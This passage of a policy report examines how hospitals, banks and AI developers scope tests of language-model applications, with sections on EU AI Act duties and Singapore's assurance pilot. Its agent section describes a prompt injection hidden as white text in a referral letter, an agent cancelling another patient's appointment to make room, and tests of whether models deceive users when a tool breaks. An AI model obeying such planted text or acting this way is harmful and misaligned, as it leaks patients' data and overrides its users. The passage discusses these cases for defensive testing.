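| Summarising | 29.5 | 26.5 |
| Writing notes | 15.1 | 20.7 |
| Diagnosis and clinical decisions | 25.1 | 11.0 |
| Anything else | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Most use stayed within the four main categories, but requests outside them, including translation and formatting, rose from five in the pilot to 742. The balance among the main categories also changed, so a test set built in the pilot's proportions would have given diagnosis more than twice its later share of use.

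The real spread was probably wider than these figures show. A model sorted each conversation by its title and the user's first message, so a conversation that began with a summary and moved on to treatment counted only as a summary.

The categories are also broad. Some geriatricians used the assistant to collect data for a score that estimates a patient's bleeding risk. It found the right data but misunderstood parts of the score. A test of whether the assistant could find information would have missed this error.

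Users' feedback became less useful as the assistant spread. Physicians in the pilot rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8 per cent. After the launch, users rated only 190 answers, less than 1 per cent of the total. Griot and colleagues suspect that the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen and behaved differently because they knew they were in a study. If users rated each type of request in proportion to how often it was made, only nine or ten of the 190 ratings concerned the unusual requests, which the hospital knew least about.

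Some ratings are also hard to interpret. One physician gave an answer a thumbs-up but commented that it had not accurately reported the details of an eye operation. The only hallucination physicians reported was a statement that a patient's doctors were considering palliative care. The physician who reported it said the statement was true, although it was not in the record.

Griot and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of conversations, or having other models look for unsafe answers. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 of the unusual requests. Even if the assistant handled all 50 well, its failure rate on such requests could be almost 6 per cent. The hospital could learn more by reading all 742, which came to fewer than five a day. If many were for translations of instructions for patients, for example, it could test translation separately and in depth.

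Before the hospital changes the model, it tests the new one on MedQA and on its own standard tasks. Selected physicians then try it in real work for a fixed period, and the hospital uses their feedback to decide whether to give it to everyone. This trial is probably the most valuable step, because MedQA scores predicted users' results poorly in Bean and colleagues' experiment. It would be better if nurses and students also took part, because they may ask different questions from physicians.

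Other hospitals are making similar choices. In July 2026, Sheba Medical Center in Israel announced that it would give its physicians, nurses, researchers and other staff a clinical assistant from OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Hospitals Follow Banks' Playbook for Taming Generic AI* (2026). The assistant answers from medical studies and guidelines, and Sheba plans to add its own protocols. The hospital has more to test each time it adds a group of users or a collection of documents.

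### Many tasks on one model

A deployer can also end up with a broad set of uses by adding narrow ones. A hospital might begin with summaries for outpatient clinics, then use the same model to draft discharge letters, code diagnoses and translate leaflets. If the hospital monitors each task separately, the work grows with each addition, and staff may miss a weakness that the tasks share.

In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring shared abilities instead. They group a hospital's uses into eight families, including summarisation, translation, classification and information retrieval, and would track each family's errors across all the tasks that rely on it. Automatic checks would screen large numbers of outputs, and people would review the flagged ones.

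They argue that general-purpose models get worse after launch for different reasons than the single-purpose programs hospitals used to monitor. Developers trained a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on a particular group of patients, so staff could expect it to become less accurate as patients changed. A general-purpose model has no such group. Its errors are more likely to come from changes in its instructions, in medical knowledge or in how people use it, and one such change can affect several tasks at once.

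Kellogg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary hospital that uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write notes from consultations and prepare discharge instructions. Staff notice missing information in each task, but too rarely to see a pattern. When they pool the reports, they discover that the model leaves out information when its input is too long. They solve the problem by shortening the input for all three tasks.

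Here is an invented example of how pooling can help. Suppose clinicians check 1,000 outputs a month from each of three tasks, and 1 per cent normally have a serious omission, or about ten per task. One month, each task has 15. In any one task, chance alone would produce 15 or more about one month in 12, so staff might reasonably ignore the increase. But the three tasks together have 45 omissions instead of 30, and chance would produce 45 or more only about one month in 160.

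Pooling can also hide a fault. Suppose omissions double to 20 in the discharge instructions and stay at ten in each of the other two tasks. Chance would produce 20 or more in the discharge instructions about one month in 300, so staff who looked at that task alone would have strong evidence of a problem. The pooled total would be 40, and chance would produce a total of 40 or more about one month in 22. Pooling ten tasks would weaken the signal further.

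Another reason to test each task separately is that tasks with the same name can require quite different abilities. In Stanford's pilots, ChatEHR did far better at summaries for clinics than at summaries of nurses' shifts, so an average over the two would not have accurately described its performance on either.

Harm also varies between tasks. A clinician reading a summary may notice that it omits an allergy, but a patient reading take-home instructions is unlikely to catch a similar mistake.

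Kellogg and colleagues accept much of this. They would keep separate oversight for very high-risk uses, such as a model that recommends treatments without a human check. They say their method does not replace evaluation before launch, and a fix for one task may not work for another. Staff also need to find out whether a fault lies in the model or in the software around it, because a fault in one tool's search step may not affect other tools.

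Their case for pooling rests on reasoning and a hypothetical example, and they report no hospital where it found a fault that separate monitoring had missed. But a hospital can do both, because once clinicians have checked the outputs, counting the errors by task and by ability takes little extra work. Defining errors the same way for every task is harder. Discharge instructions should leave out most of what is in a clinical summary, so "missing information" has to mean something like "missing information that this reader needs".

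Neither method covers uses that the hospital does not know about. Kellogg and colleagues warn that staff may write their own instructions for a model and never report them, and suggest rewarding staff who report theirs. A hospital that only punishes unapproved uses will probably hear about fewer of them.

### Applications that act through tools

A summarising tool can harm a patient only if someone relies on what it writes, but an agent can do harm directly. OpenAI introduced agents that operate healthcare software on a computer in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, published on November 16, 2026.

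Suppose a hospital uses such an agent to book follow-up appointments. This intended use is as narrow as the summarising tool's. But if the agent works through a receptionist's account, it can also cancel appointments, change patients' addresses and send messages. A written statement of intended use will not prevent any of this, so the hospital has to consider everything the account allows.

Restricting permissions is the easiest first step. If the account allows 40 actions and booking requires three, the hospital should remove the other 37, because testing could only put an upper limit on how often the agent would misuse them. Testers should then try the forbidden actions to check that the software blocks them.

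Some dangerous permissions have to stay because the agent needs them. An agent that sends reminders must be able to send messages, so it could put one patient's details in a message to another patient. The hospital needs to test for this, even though leaking information is not part of the agent's task.

Another danger is prompt injection, in which a document contains hostile instructions. A referral letter could include an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the patient's record to an outside address. A receptionist would not see it, but the agent might read and follow it.

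Testers can plant such instructions in letters, emails and calendar entries, then check both what the agent wrote and what it did. A low success rate offers only limited reassurance, because an attacker can send many letters and needs only one to work.

Unexpected actions are harder to test because nobody can list them all. Testers can instead create situations that might lead an agent to do something it shouldn't, such as a full clinic, an expired password or a warning that blocks the next step. If the clinic is full, a safe agent would stop and ask for help, while an unsafe one might cancel another patient's appointment to make room. A test that checked only whether the agent booked the appointment would count the cancellation as a success.

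The hospital should therefore run the agent on a copy of its system with invented patients and compare every record before and after the run. It can treat any change outside the task as a failure, including changes that nobody thought to forbid.

Deployers can borrow ideas from similar tests that developers run. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card includes tests of whether the model respects warnings, deceives users when a search tool is broken, or responds to messages from other agents when it should not. A hospital could adapt the broken-tool test by disconnecting the appointment calendar and checking whether the agent reports the problem or claims to have booked the appointment.

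GPT-6 Astra did well in the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in. But a good result in a developer's test cannot replace the hospital's own tests, because the hospital's agent will have different tools and limits.

These tests are broader than the intended use but much narrower than a developer's. The hospital needs to test what its booking agent can affect through its tools, but has no reason to test whether the agent can design a circuit board. If one of those tools is an unrestricted web browser, the agent can reach almost any public website. The hospital would then face nearly the same testing problem as the developer, so it would usually do better to block the browser.

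### A developer's test of clinical work

Developers need depth when they build for a particular field. In April 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is free to verified physicians, pharmacists and some other health workers in the United States, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI released a benchmark, HealthBench Professional, at the same time.

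Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark from real clinicians' tasks, and physicians wrote the rubrics. In about a third of the examples, physicians tried to make a model fail. For comparison, physicians also wrote answers in their own specialties, with web access and no time limit. GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored higher than the physicians, every other model tested, and GPT-5.4 on its own.

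This result is impressive because few doctors have unlimited time for a question. The comparison with plain GPT-5.4 shows that the application around the model improved the answers. OpenAI was acting partly as an integrator and tested the product that clinicians would use.

A hospital still cannot use the benchmark's average score to estimate how often the product fails in ordinary work, because physicians designed many of the examples to be difficult. The scoring may also miss some dangerous errors, as the original HealthBench rubrics did in Farrow and colleagues' experiment.

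OpenAI created both the benchmark and the product that came first on it. An independent test might produce the same result, but it would probably not include exactly the same tasks or reward the same qualities.

HealthBench Professional is much deeper than a medical exam but shallower than a hospital's own test. It has realistic tasks and specialist scoring, but it lacks the hospital's records and clinicians who might overlook a mistake at the end of a shift. OpenAI also runs health tests on its general-purpose models. Its system card for *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update to two models, lists results for HealthBench and a separate mental-health benchmark.

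### Trials of help with dangerous biology

In biology, developers need depth because the possible harm is severe. They want to know whether a model would enable an untrained person to do dangerous laboratory work, and written questions don't reliably show this. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a novice using o3 might not know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer or have the manual skill to follow a right one.

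Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial, and its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the filters that normally screen dangerous requests were off.

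Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together modelled producing a virus. Staff who assessed the results did not know which group a participant was in.

The trial found no sign that AI helped novices complete the three core tasks: four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) did so. It did find signs of smaller benefits. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

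The range is wide because the work was much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

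Participants' experience helps explain the result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. By the end, people in the AI group considered AI less useful than they had in the second week.

Tests on a computer produced very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also outperformed experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

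The two findings are compatible because answering a hard question about an experiment takes different skills from carrying it out. A developer that ran only the computer-based test could overestimate the immediate danger. One that ran only the laboratory trial could miss how much the models help with planning, which may matter more to someone who already has laboratory skills.

Developers' own trials have usually been much smaller than Active Site's. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, lists a 2025 trial by Anthropic with eight to ten people in each group. In that trial, Claude Opus 4 improved performance by an estimated factor of 2.53 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.70. A separate Anthropic laboratory trial with eight people found no evidence of help. Groups this small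 can reveal a dramatic effect but cannot measure a moderate one precisely.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent example. Before releasing Beam, the company compared how much Beam and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped novices write a plan for dangerous biological work. Participants did not know which model they had, and assessors scored the plans against 14 indicators. Nobody did any laboratory work, and Reflection says the results were not statistically significant. The company used them as only one input to its assessment and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

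Reflection's choice of comparison also limits what the trial can show. The trial was designed to measure how much danger Beam adds when Kimi K3 is already available. Even if both models helped novices a great deal, the difference between them could be zero. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet alone, which is a better way to measure how much the models help in total.

Large trials are also slow. Two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out while Active Site's participants were still in the laboratory, and the results appeared six months after the last session. SecureBio had 18 days between its first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its final report, and OpenAI released the model four days later. An eight-week trial would not fit into that schedule. To get this kind of evidence before a release, a developer has to start with an early version of the model, or combine a trial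 of an older model with quicker tests of how much the new one has improved.

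## Who must supply which evidence

Developers and deployers each hold evidence that the other needs, but they may keep it private unless law or contract requires them to share it. The European Union's AI Act sets out in some detail which evidence each must supply. Three US states also require evidence from developers, but only about severe risks.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Under the Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model is the model's provider. A company that builds an application and sells it, or uses it under its own name, is the provider of a system, and is usually the integrator.

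The Act applies its strictest rules for systems to those it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. A tool that reviews money-laundering alerts does none of these things, so it is probably not high-risk. A tool that summarises patients' records could be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs outside approval.

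| Role in the Act | Typical organisation | Main duties to supply evidence | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | AI company | Document the model and its test results for regulators, and explain its abilities and limits to integrators | Since August 2025 |
| Provider of a model with "systemic risk" | Company with one of the most capable models | Also test the model against attacks, assess large-scale dangers and report serious incidents | Since August 2025 |
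| Provider of a high-risk system | Medical software firm | Manage risks, measure accuracy for the intended use and monitor the system after sale | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Hospital | Follow the instructions, supervise and monitor the system, and report dangers | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

The later date in the last two rows applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, partly because the technical standards for them were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last revised in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on quality management. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. So in December 2026, developers of these models have enforceable duties,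 while a hospital and its software supplier have at least another year before theirs begin.

The rules for high-risk systems come closest to requiring a deep test. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that the provider must document the system's accuracy for its intended purpose, including its accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it will be used. For example, good average accuracy would not be enough if a medical tool worked badly for patients with kidney disease.

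Deployers have lighter duties. Under Article 26, a hospital must assign competent people to supervise a high-risk system and give them the authority they need. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and representative. If the hospital has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. Banks can meet their duty to monitor the system by following the governance rules in financial services law.

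Article 26 does not require the hospital to test the tool on its own records before using it, so the hospital could comply fully and still start using the tool without knowing how often it leaves out an allergy.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the duties of a high-risk provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

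The third is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose a hospital buys a general chat assistant for writing letters, and the personnel department instructs it to rank job applicants. The hospital has changed no code, but once the high-risk rules apply, it would have to manage the risks, document the system's accuracy and monitor it as if the hospital had built a recruitment product.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either changes the system's intended purpose or affects whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems. This definition appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. Changing the colour of a summary's headings would not count, but replacing the model could if the new one made more errors and the provider had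 not planned for the change.

The same document shows that a system's intended purpose depends partly on the provider's advertisements. A provider that advertises a tool for emergency departments may therefore find it hard to argue later that it intended the tool only for outpatient clinics.

An organisation that builds its own application can become a provider without modifying anything. The Brussels hospital that built a chat assistant into its record system would be both provider and deployer if the assistant counted as high-risk.

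When a customer turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider has to help. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is reasonable for the seller of a cheap chatbot, which cannot support every customer who finds a new use for it. But it also means that the personnel department in the example could leave the hospital with all the duties of a provider and no right to the original provider's help.

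### What model providers must tell integrators

*Article 53* requires a model's provider to keep two sets of documents. One describes how the provider trained and tested the model, including the test results, and goes to regulators if they ask. The other goes to companies that want to build on the model. It must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties.

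*Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the second set, including the tasks the model is meant for, the rules on acceptable use, and the format and maximum size of its inputs. Test results are not required, so an integrator could receive every item without learning how often the model invents facts in a summary. The integrator could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without such figures, but the Act does not settle the point.

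Integrators that build high-risk systems have a stronger claim to help from their suppliers. Article 25 requires an integrator and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the integrator needs to comply. The amended text explicitly names AI models but does not specify which information is necessary, and any standard contract terms that the Commission recommends will be voluntary.

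Providers of models with public weights do not have to produce either set of documents if the licence is free and open-source and the model does not pose systemic risk. The duty to make a written agreement has no such exemption for general-purpose models. But a hospital that downloads a model may have no contract with its developer, and it is hard to see how the two would reach an agreement.

An integrator that believes a model's provider is breaking the rules can complain to the European Commission, using a form published on July 31, 2026. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) promises confidential treatment but does not accept anonymous complaints. A small company may hesitate to complain about a supplier that it cannot easily replace. The channel is open only to those who have built a system on the model, which excludes a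 hospital that only uses a finished product.

### State laws on severe risks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, summarise their assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

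New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. The RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

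These laws concern severe risks, not whether a model is fit for a particular job. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The risk must also be of a certain kind, such as help with making a biological weapon. If a summary left out an allergy and a patient died, the death would not meet this definition. The EU's definition of a serious incident does include a single death if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it.

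A developer could therefore comply with all three state laws without testing its model on a patient's record. The laws still help a hospital, because a published framework and an independent audit may show whether a developer takes safety seriously. But the hospital has to get evidence about summaries another way, usually through its contract.

### What each side knows

Developers know what material they used in training, how earlier versions behaved and which faults they tried to fix. They also know about planned updates and hear about problems from many customers. Deployers know what real inputs look like, who reads the outputs and what happens next. The integrator, who sits between the developer and the deployer, knows how the model behaves when combined with the search step and filters.

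Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, use this difference to divide responsibility for fairness. They think too little is known about how training choices affect fairness in later use to hold developers to a particular outcome. Instead, they want the companies that supply models to study these effects and disclose who their customers are. They want those who build and run applications to test for unfairness in use and disclose information about their users.

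One example is speech recognition, which makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer can measure the difference in accuracy. If a hospital uses the software to write consultation notes, only the hospital can find out whether doctors correct those mistakes before they affect treatment.

Raman and colleagues' proposal depends on the information reaching someone who will act on it. They acknowledge that disclosure does not guarantee accountability and can do harm if it reveals sensitive information.

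### What a useful handover contains

A hospital could ask its supplier for five things, and the supplier could ask the developer for most of the same ones.

| Item | Example for a summarising tool | What the hospital can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tested configurations | The model version, instructions, search step and maximum record length used in each test | Identify the results that come from a set-up like its own |
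| Known failures | The tool often misses allergies in scanned tables | Write test records that contain scanned tables |
| Results by task | Serious omissions in outpatient and discharge summaries, with the number of cases and the scoring method | Decide which task needs the most local testing |
| Notice of model changes | The date, the new version, what has changed and how long the old version will remain available | Retest before switching |
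| A route for reporting faults | A named contact, a deadline for replies and warnings about faults that other customers find | Get a fault fixed, and learn from other hospitals' mistakes |

Schnurr suggests similar contents for the agreements that the EU requires, including incidents in other systems that use the same model and factors that might worsen performance. Some of this information, such as a model's purpose, can be public, while test procedures may need a confidentiality agreement. Schnurr proposes that a regulator or a trusted outside organisation check the most sensitive material, such as security weaknesses, and tell the customer only the conclusion.

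Schnurr also says that suppliers should tell customers about updates without waiting to be asked, because customers cannot ask about a change they have not heard of. Customers should ask when they need something specific, for example while investigating an error.

Information can get lost or delayed between organisations. Suppose a developer discovers that an update makes its model leave some allergies out of patient summaries. It tells a cloud company, which tells a medical software firm, which tells the hospital. If each of these three steps takes five days, a hospital that produces 500 summaries a day will have produced 7,500 before it finds out. A direct warning would be faster, but the developer may not know that the hospital uses its model.

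Schnurr nevertheless prefers that information pass along the chain, because a company cannot make agreements with suppliers it cannot identify. Under this proposal, suppliers would owe information only to customers with whom they have a contract about the high-risk system, and could rule out high-risk uses in their terms. They could not rely on those terms if they had knowingly accepted such a use, for example by marketing their product for it. The paper comes from CERRE, a research centre whose project had support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and these limits would suit large suppliers. The practical argument is still sound for a supplier such as a web search service, which may not know that a hospital's tool uses it. It is weaker for an AI company that sells models to medical software firms and could easily warn them all.

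Deployers also need to report faults to developers. A developer can investigate an error much more easily with the record that caused it, but a hospital usually cannot send a patient's record to an outside company. The hospital could instead send an invented record that triggers the same error.

### How much notice a hospital needs

Notice of a model change is useful only if it leaves time to test. Checking 3,000 test cases takes about 1,000 hours, so five clinicians working on it full time would need five weeks. A hospital that receives two weeks' notice would have to switch to a model it has not fully tested or stop using the tool.

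A smaller test of 300 cases would take the same clinicians two and a half days, but could rule out only failure rates above 1 per cent. This might be enough for a minor update, especially if the hospital keeps the old model available and checks more summaries than usual in the first few weeks.

The contract should therefore fix the model version and state how long the old version will remain available after a notice. It should also cover changes to the instructions, filters and search step. Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice* reports that practitioners and policy analysts at an October 2024 workshop recommended that integrators keep retesting as models change. Integrators can do this properly only if they know when a change is coming.

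### What integrators worry about and test

In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied people who build software on existing models. They interviewed 18 of these developers for about an hour each and surveyed 86. They also took 874 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms, and sorted them by type of failure.

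The table compares how important the survey respondents considered six concerns, on a scale from 1 to 5, with how often each appeared in the incident reports. A report could involve more than one concern.

| Concern | Importance | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in fine-tuning data | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Leaks of private data | 4.55 | 2% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Unreliable behaviour | 4.27 | 50.3% |
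| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 30.9% |

Respondents gave the lowest score to unintended use, which includes relying on software too much or using it for a job it was not built for. Yet it played a part in almost a third of the incidents. A hospital risks this kind of failure when clinicians stop checking summaries, or start using them in an emergency department where nobody has tested them.

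The mismatch may be smaller than it looks. All six scores are high and close together. The public can see a wrong answer more easily than a fault in training data, so the database probably undercounts data problems. The database also includes self-driving car failures, and few people in the study were likely building self-driving cars.

Fourteen of the 18 interviewees described testing their models for safety, but the tests varied widely. One team picked questions at random and checked whether the answers seemed safe. Others combined automatic scoring with human review of the worst results. Eight interviewees relied partly on their model suppliers to follow good safety practice. In the survey, 12.8 per cent of respondents said they never collected user feedback about safety.

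Respondents agreed most strongly that poor documentation and a shortage of staff held them back, and both scored 4.26 out of 5. About 85 per cent also said that they lacked suitable benchmarks and measures. One interviewee complained that published benchmarks often did not match their task, and another that they could not tell from any measure whether a model was safe enough.

These answers support the case for a better handover, but documentation helps only if people read it. Only five interviewees described studying a model's published information to understand its risks. The study cannot show whether the others skipped it because it contained so little they could use, or whether they would skip better documents too.

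The interviewees may also be more careful than most integrators. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 people through Hugging Face, of whom 13 took part, and found the other five participants among their own contacts. People who care about safety are more likely to spend an hour discussing it, so integrators in general may test even less thoroughly than those interviewed.

### Who should run the tests, and who should pay

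The main argument for making deployers test is that failures depend on the setting. For this reason, Wang and colleagues would generally regulate uses rather than models. Schnurr notes that, in principle, a company can test a finished system without help from its suppliers. For example, a hospital can count the allergies missing from a model's summaries without knowing how the developer trained the model.

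But many organisations that could in principle run such a test lack the means to do so. In Gao and colleagues' survey of respondents working in information technology, 83 per cent agreed that they lacked the staff to deal with AI safety, and 74 per cent that they lacked the time or money. A small hospital with no AI engineers would probably find the work harder still. If the law simply made the hospital responsible, it might run a poor test, trust the supplier's figures or give up a tool that would have helped its patients.

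Making developers test every use would not solve the problem either, because they have too many customers to examine each one's work closely. The integrator is often better placed to test than the developer or the deployer. For example, a medical software firm that sells the same tool to many hospitals knows what the tool is for and can spread the cost of a large test across all of them. The drawback is that the firm profits from a good result.

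Hospitals could also share the work. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same tool and each checks 3,000 summaries. Together they would spend 100,000 hours. If they instead shared one test of 3,000 summaries and each checked 300 of its own, they would spend 11,000 hours:

1,000 + (100 × 100) = 11,000.

The shared test could show that serious failures are rare across the group. The local tests would look for hospitals where the tool works unusually badly. If an unusual letter layout raised the tool's failure rate at one hospital to 2 per cent, that hospital would have a 99.8 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure in 300 independent cases. At a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, the chance would be about 78 per cent. Sharing saves almost nine-tenths of the work but gives each hospital weaker evidence about its own records. It also works only if the hospitals use the same version of the tool with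 the same settings.

An outside assessor could run the shared test. Specialist firms already do such work, as in Singapore's pilot. An assessor could see confidential material that a developer would not show its customers, and could keep the test records secret. Participants in the 2024 workshop recommended withholding some test material so that developers cannot train a model to do well on it.

An assessor that depends on the supplier for its income may be reluctant to report a bad result. Hospitals could reduce this risk by choosing the assessor themselves and receiving its full report, even if the supplier pays. The supplier would probably raise its price to cover the test, but all its customers would then share the cost. If one hospital paid instead and published the results, the others could use them for free, so each might wait for another to go first.

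Each hospital would still have to do part of the work itself. An assessor can prepare summaries with planted errors, but to find out how many of those errors its clinicians miss, the hospital has to give them time to read the summaries.

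## How to choose the scope of an evaluation

Few organisations publish how they decide what to test. The largest set of public examples comes from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which the AI Verify Foundation paired 17 deployers with 16 testing firms between February and May 2025.

The pilot had five rules. Every application had to use a language model or a similar model that also handles images or sound. It had to be in use or intended for use, not purely experimental. Participants had to run technical tests instead of reviewing procedures, and test the application and not just the model. The tester had to come from a different organisation than the one that built or deployed the application.

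### What the pilot's participants tested

Fifteen of the 17 deployers prioritised the risk of inaccurate or incomplete answers. Nine prioritised breaches of the rules for their use, nine prioritised harmful content, and only three prioritised the disclosure of private data. These priorities are similar to the pattern in the incident reports that Gao and colleagues analysed, where unreliable behaviour was common and leaks were rare.

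Participants rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to look for harmful content in applications for the public. Thirteen had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Most tested a few hundred cases, and many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS told the AI Verify Foundation that running tests was easy compared with "knowing what tests to execute and how to interpret the results".

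Interpretation went wrong in the pilot's own report. A few hundred cases without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 1 per cent. For rarer failures, a contributor from the testing firm Guardrails AI wrote that about 10,000 prompts would catch a failure that happens once in 10,000 cases, with 99.99 per cent confidence. IMDA repeats the figure in its Starter Kit. But the chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 independent prompts is only

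1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63,

or 63 per cent. Reaching 99.99 per cent would take about 92,000 prompts. A deployer that relied on the published figure would be far too confident in a clean result.

The foundation and IMDA did not ask for the test results, so the pilot shows what organisations chose to test but not how safe their applications were. It also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether outside testers find more faults than a deployer's own staff, or whether the tested applications became safer than similar untested ones. The testing firms sell these services and contributed to the published accounts, so their praise for outside testing deserves little weight. The accounts are more useful as a record of what people tested, how many test cases they used and how long the testing took.

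### Colonoscopy reports and money-laundering alerts

Changi General Hospital in Singapore has a tool that reads reports on patients' colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) and on any tissue doctors removed. It extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and uses US guidelines to recommend when the patient should have another examination. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the consulting firm SoftServe tested the tool.

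The hospital already scored the summaries' quality automatically but did not know whether to trust the score. Such a score may give every fact the same weight, so a summary with the wrong number of polyps could still score well. SoftServe took about 100 old reports, with patients' names removed, for which experts had supplied the correct answers. It compared the eight facts, and then the recommendations, with the experts' answers. It also coded the guidelines as fixed rules to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts.

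Some recommendations were right even though one of the facts was wrong, probably because different findings can lead to the same advice. Testing only the recommendations would have counted these as successes, although the same mistake could change the advice for another patient. SoftServe also found that its own program did not cover a few unusual cases, so testers need to check their reference standard too.

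The work took about 30 hours, which is little time for what it revealed, and it could help the hospital improve the tool. But the hospital wanted to use the tool widely without having someone check every summary, and 100 reports are far too few to show that this would be safe. Even if the tool had made no mistakes in them, its error rate could have been 3 per cent.

The financial example is close to the bank's compliance tool. FinMate, from the software firm Tookitaki, writes a summary of each money-laundering alert and answers investigators' questions, and the investigator decides what to do. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025), the testing company Resaro checked 400 summaries and 300 answers. Half the summaries came from ordinary alerts in English and a quarter from alerts in Mandarin. For the rest, Resaro added faults to the data, such as misspelt names and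 negative ages. Some questions were requests for things that investigators should not get, such as another customer's details or tips on closing alerts automatically.

Resaro had no real customer data, so it used invented alerts. This made scoring easier, because the testers knew which names, dates and amounts should appear. But real alerts may be messier, and Resaro ran the tests on Tookitaki's systems instead of a bank's. The work took about 150 hours. A bank could learn from the results how accurately FinMate reports the facts, but not how many suspicious alerts investigators would wrongly close after reading what FinMate wrote.

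Standard Chartered, an international bank, tested a tool that drafts emails from its wealth managers to clients. The bank started with nine areas of risk and chose two, internal compliance and reputation (AI Verify Foundation, *StanChart X PwC Solutions*, 2025). The accounting firm PwC turned the tool's instructions into a checklist and had a model score the drafts against it. Such a test can show whether the tool follows its instructions, but not whether the instructions leave out an important rule.

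The bank expected to spend about 100 hours testing a tool that drafts emails for a manager to review, and PwC expected to spend about 520. Together, that is about 20 times the hospital's 30 hours for a tool that advises when patients should return for a colonoscopy. The hospital's figure may leave out the time experts spent labelling reports. Still, the effort seems to have depended more on how hard the test was to build than on how much harm a mistake could do.

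### Later tests in the sandbox

The pilot led to an ongoing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. By May 2026 the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2026). It has much the same weaknesses as the pilot as a source of evidence. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), a briefing for participants, says that results stay confidential and that testers can use the scheme to find customers.

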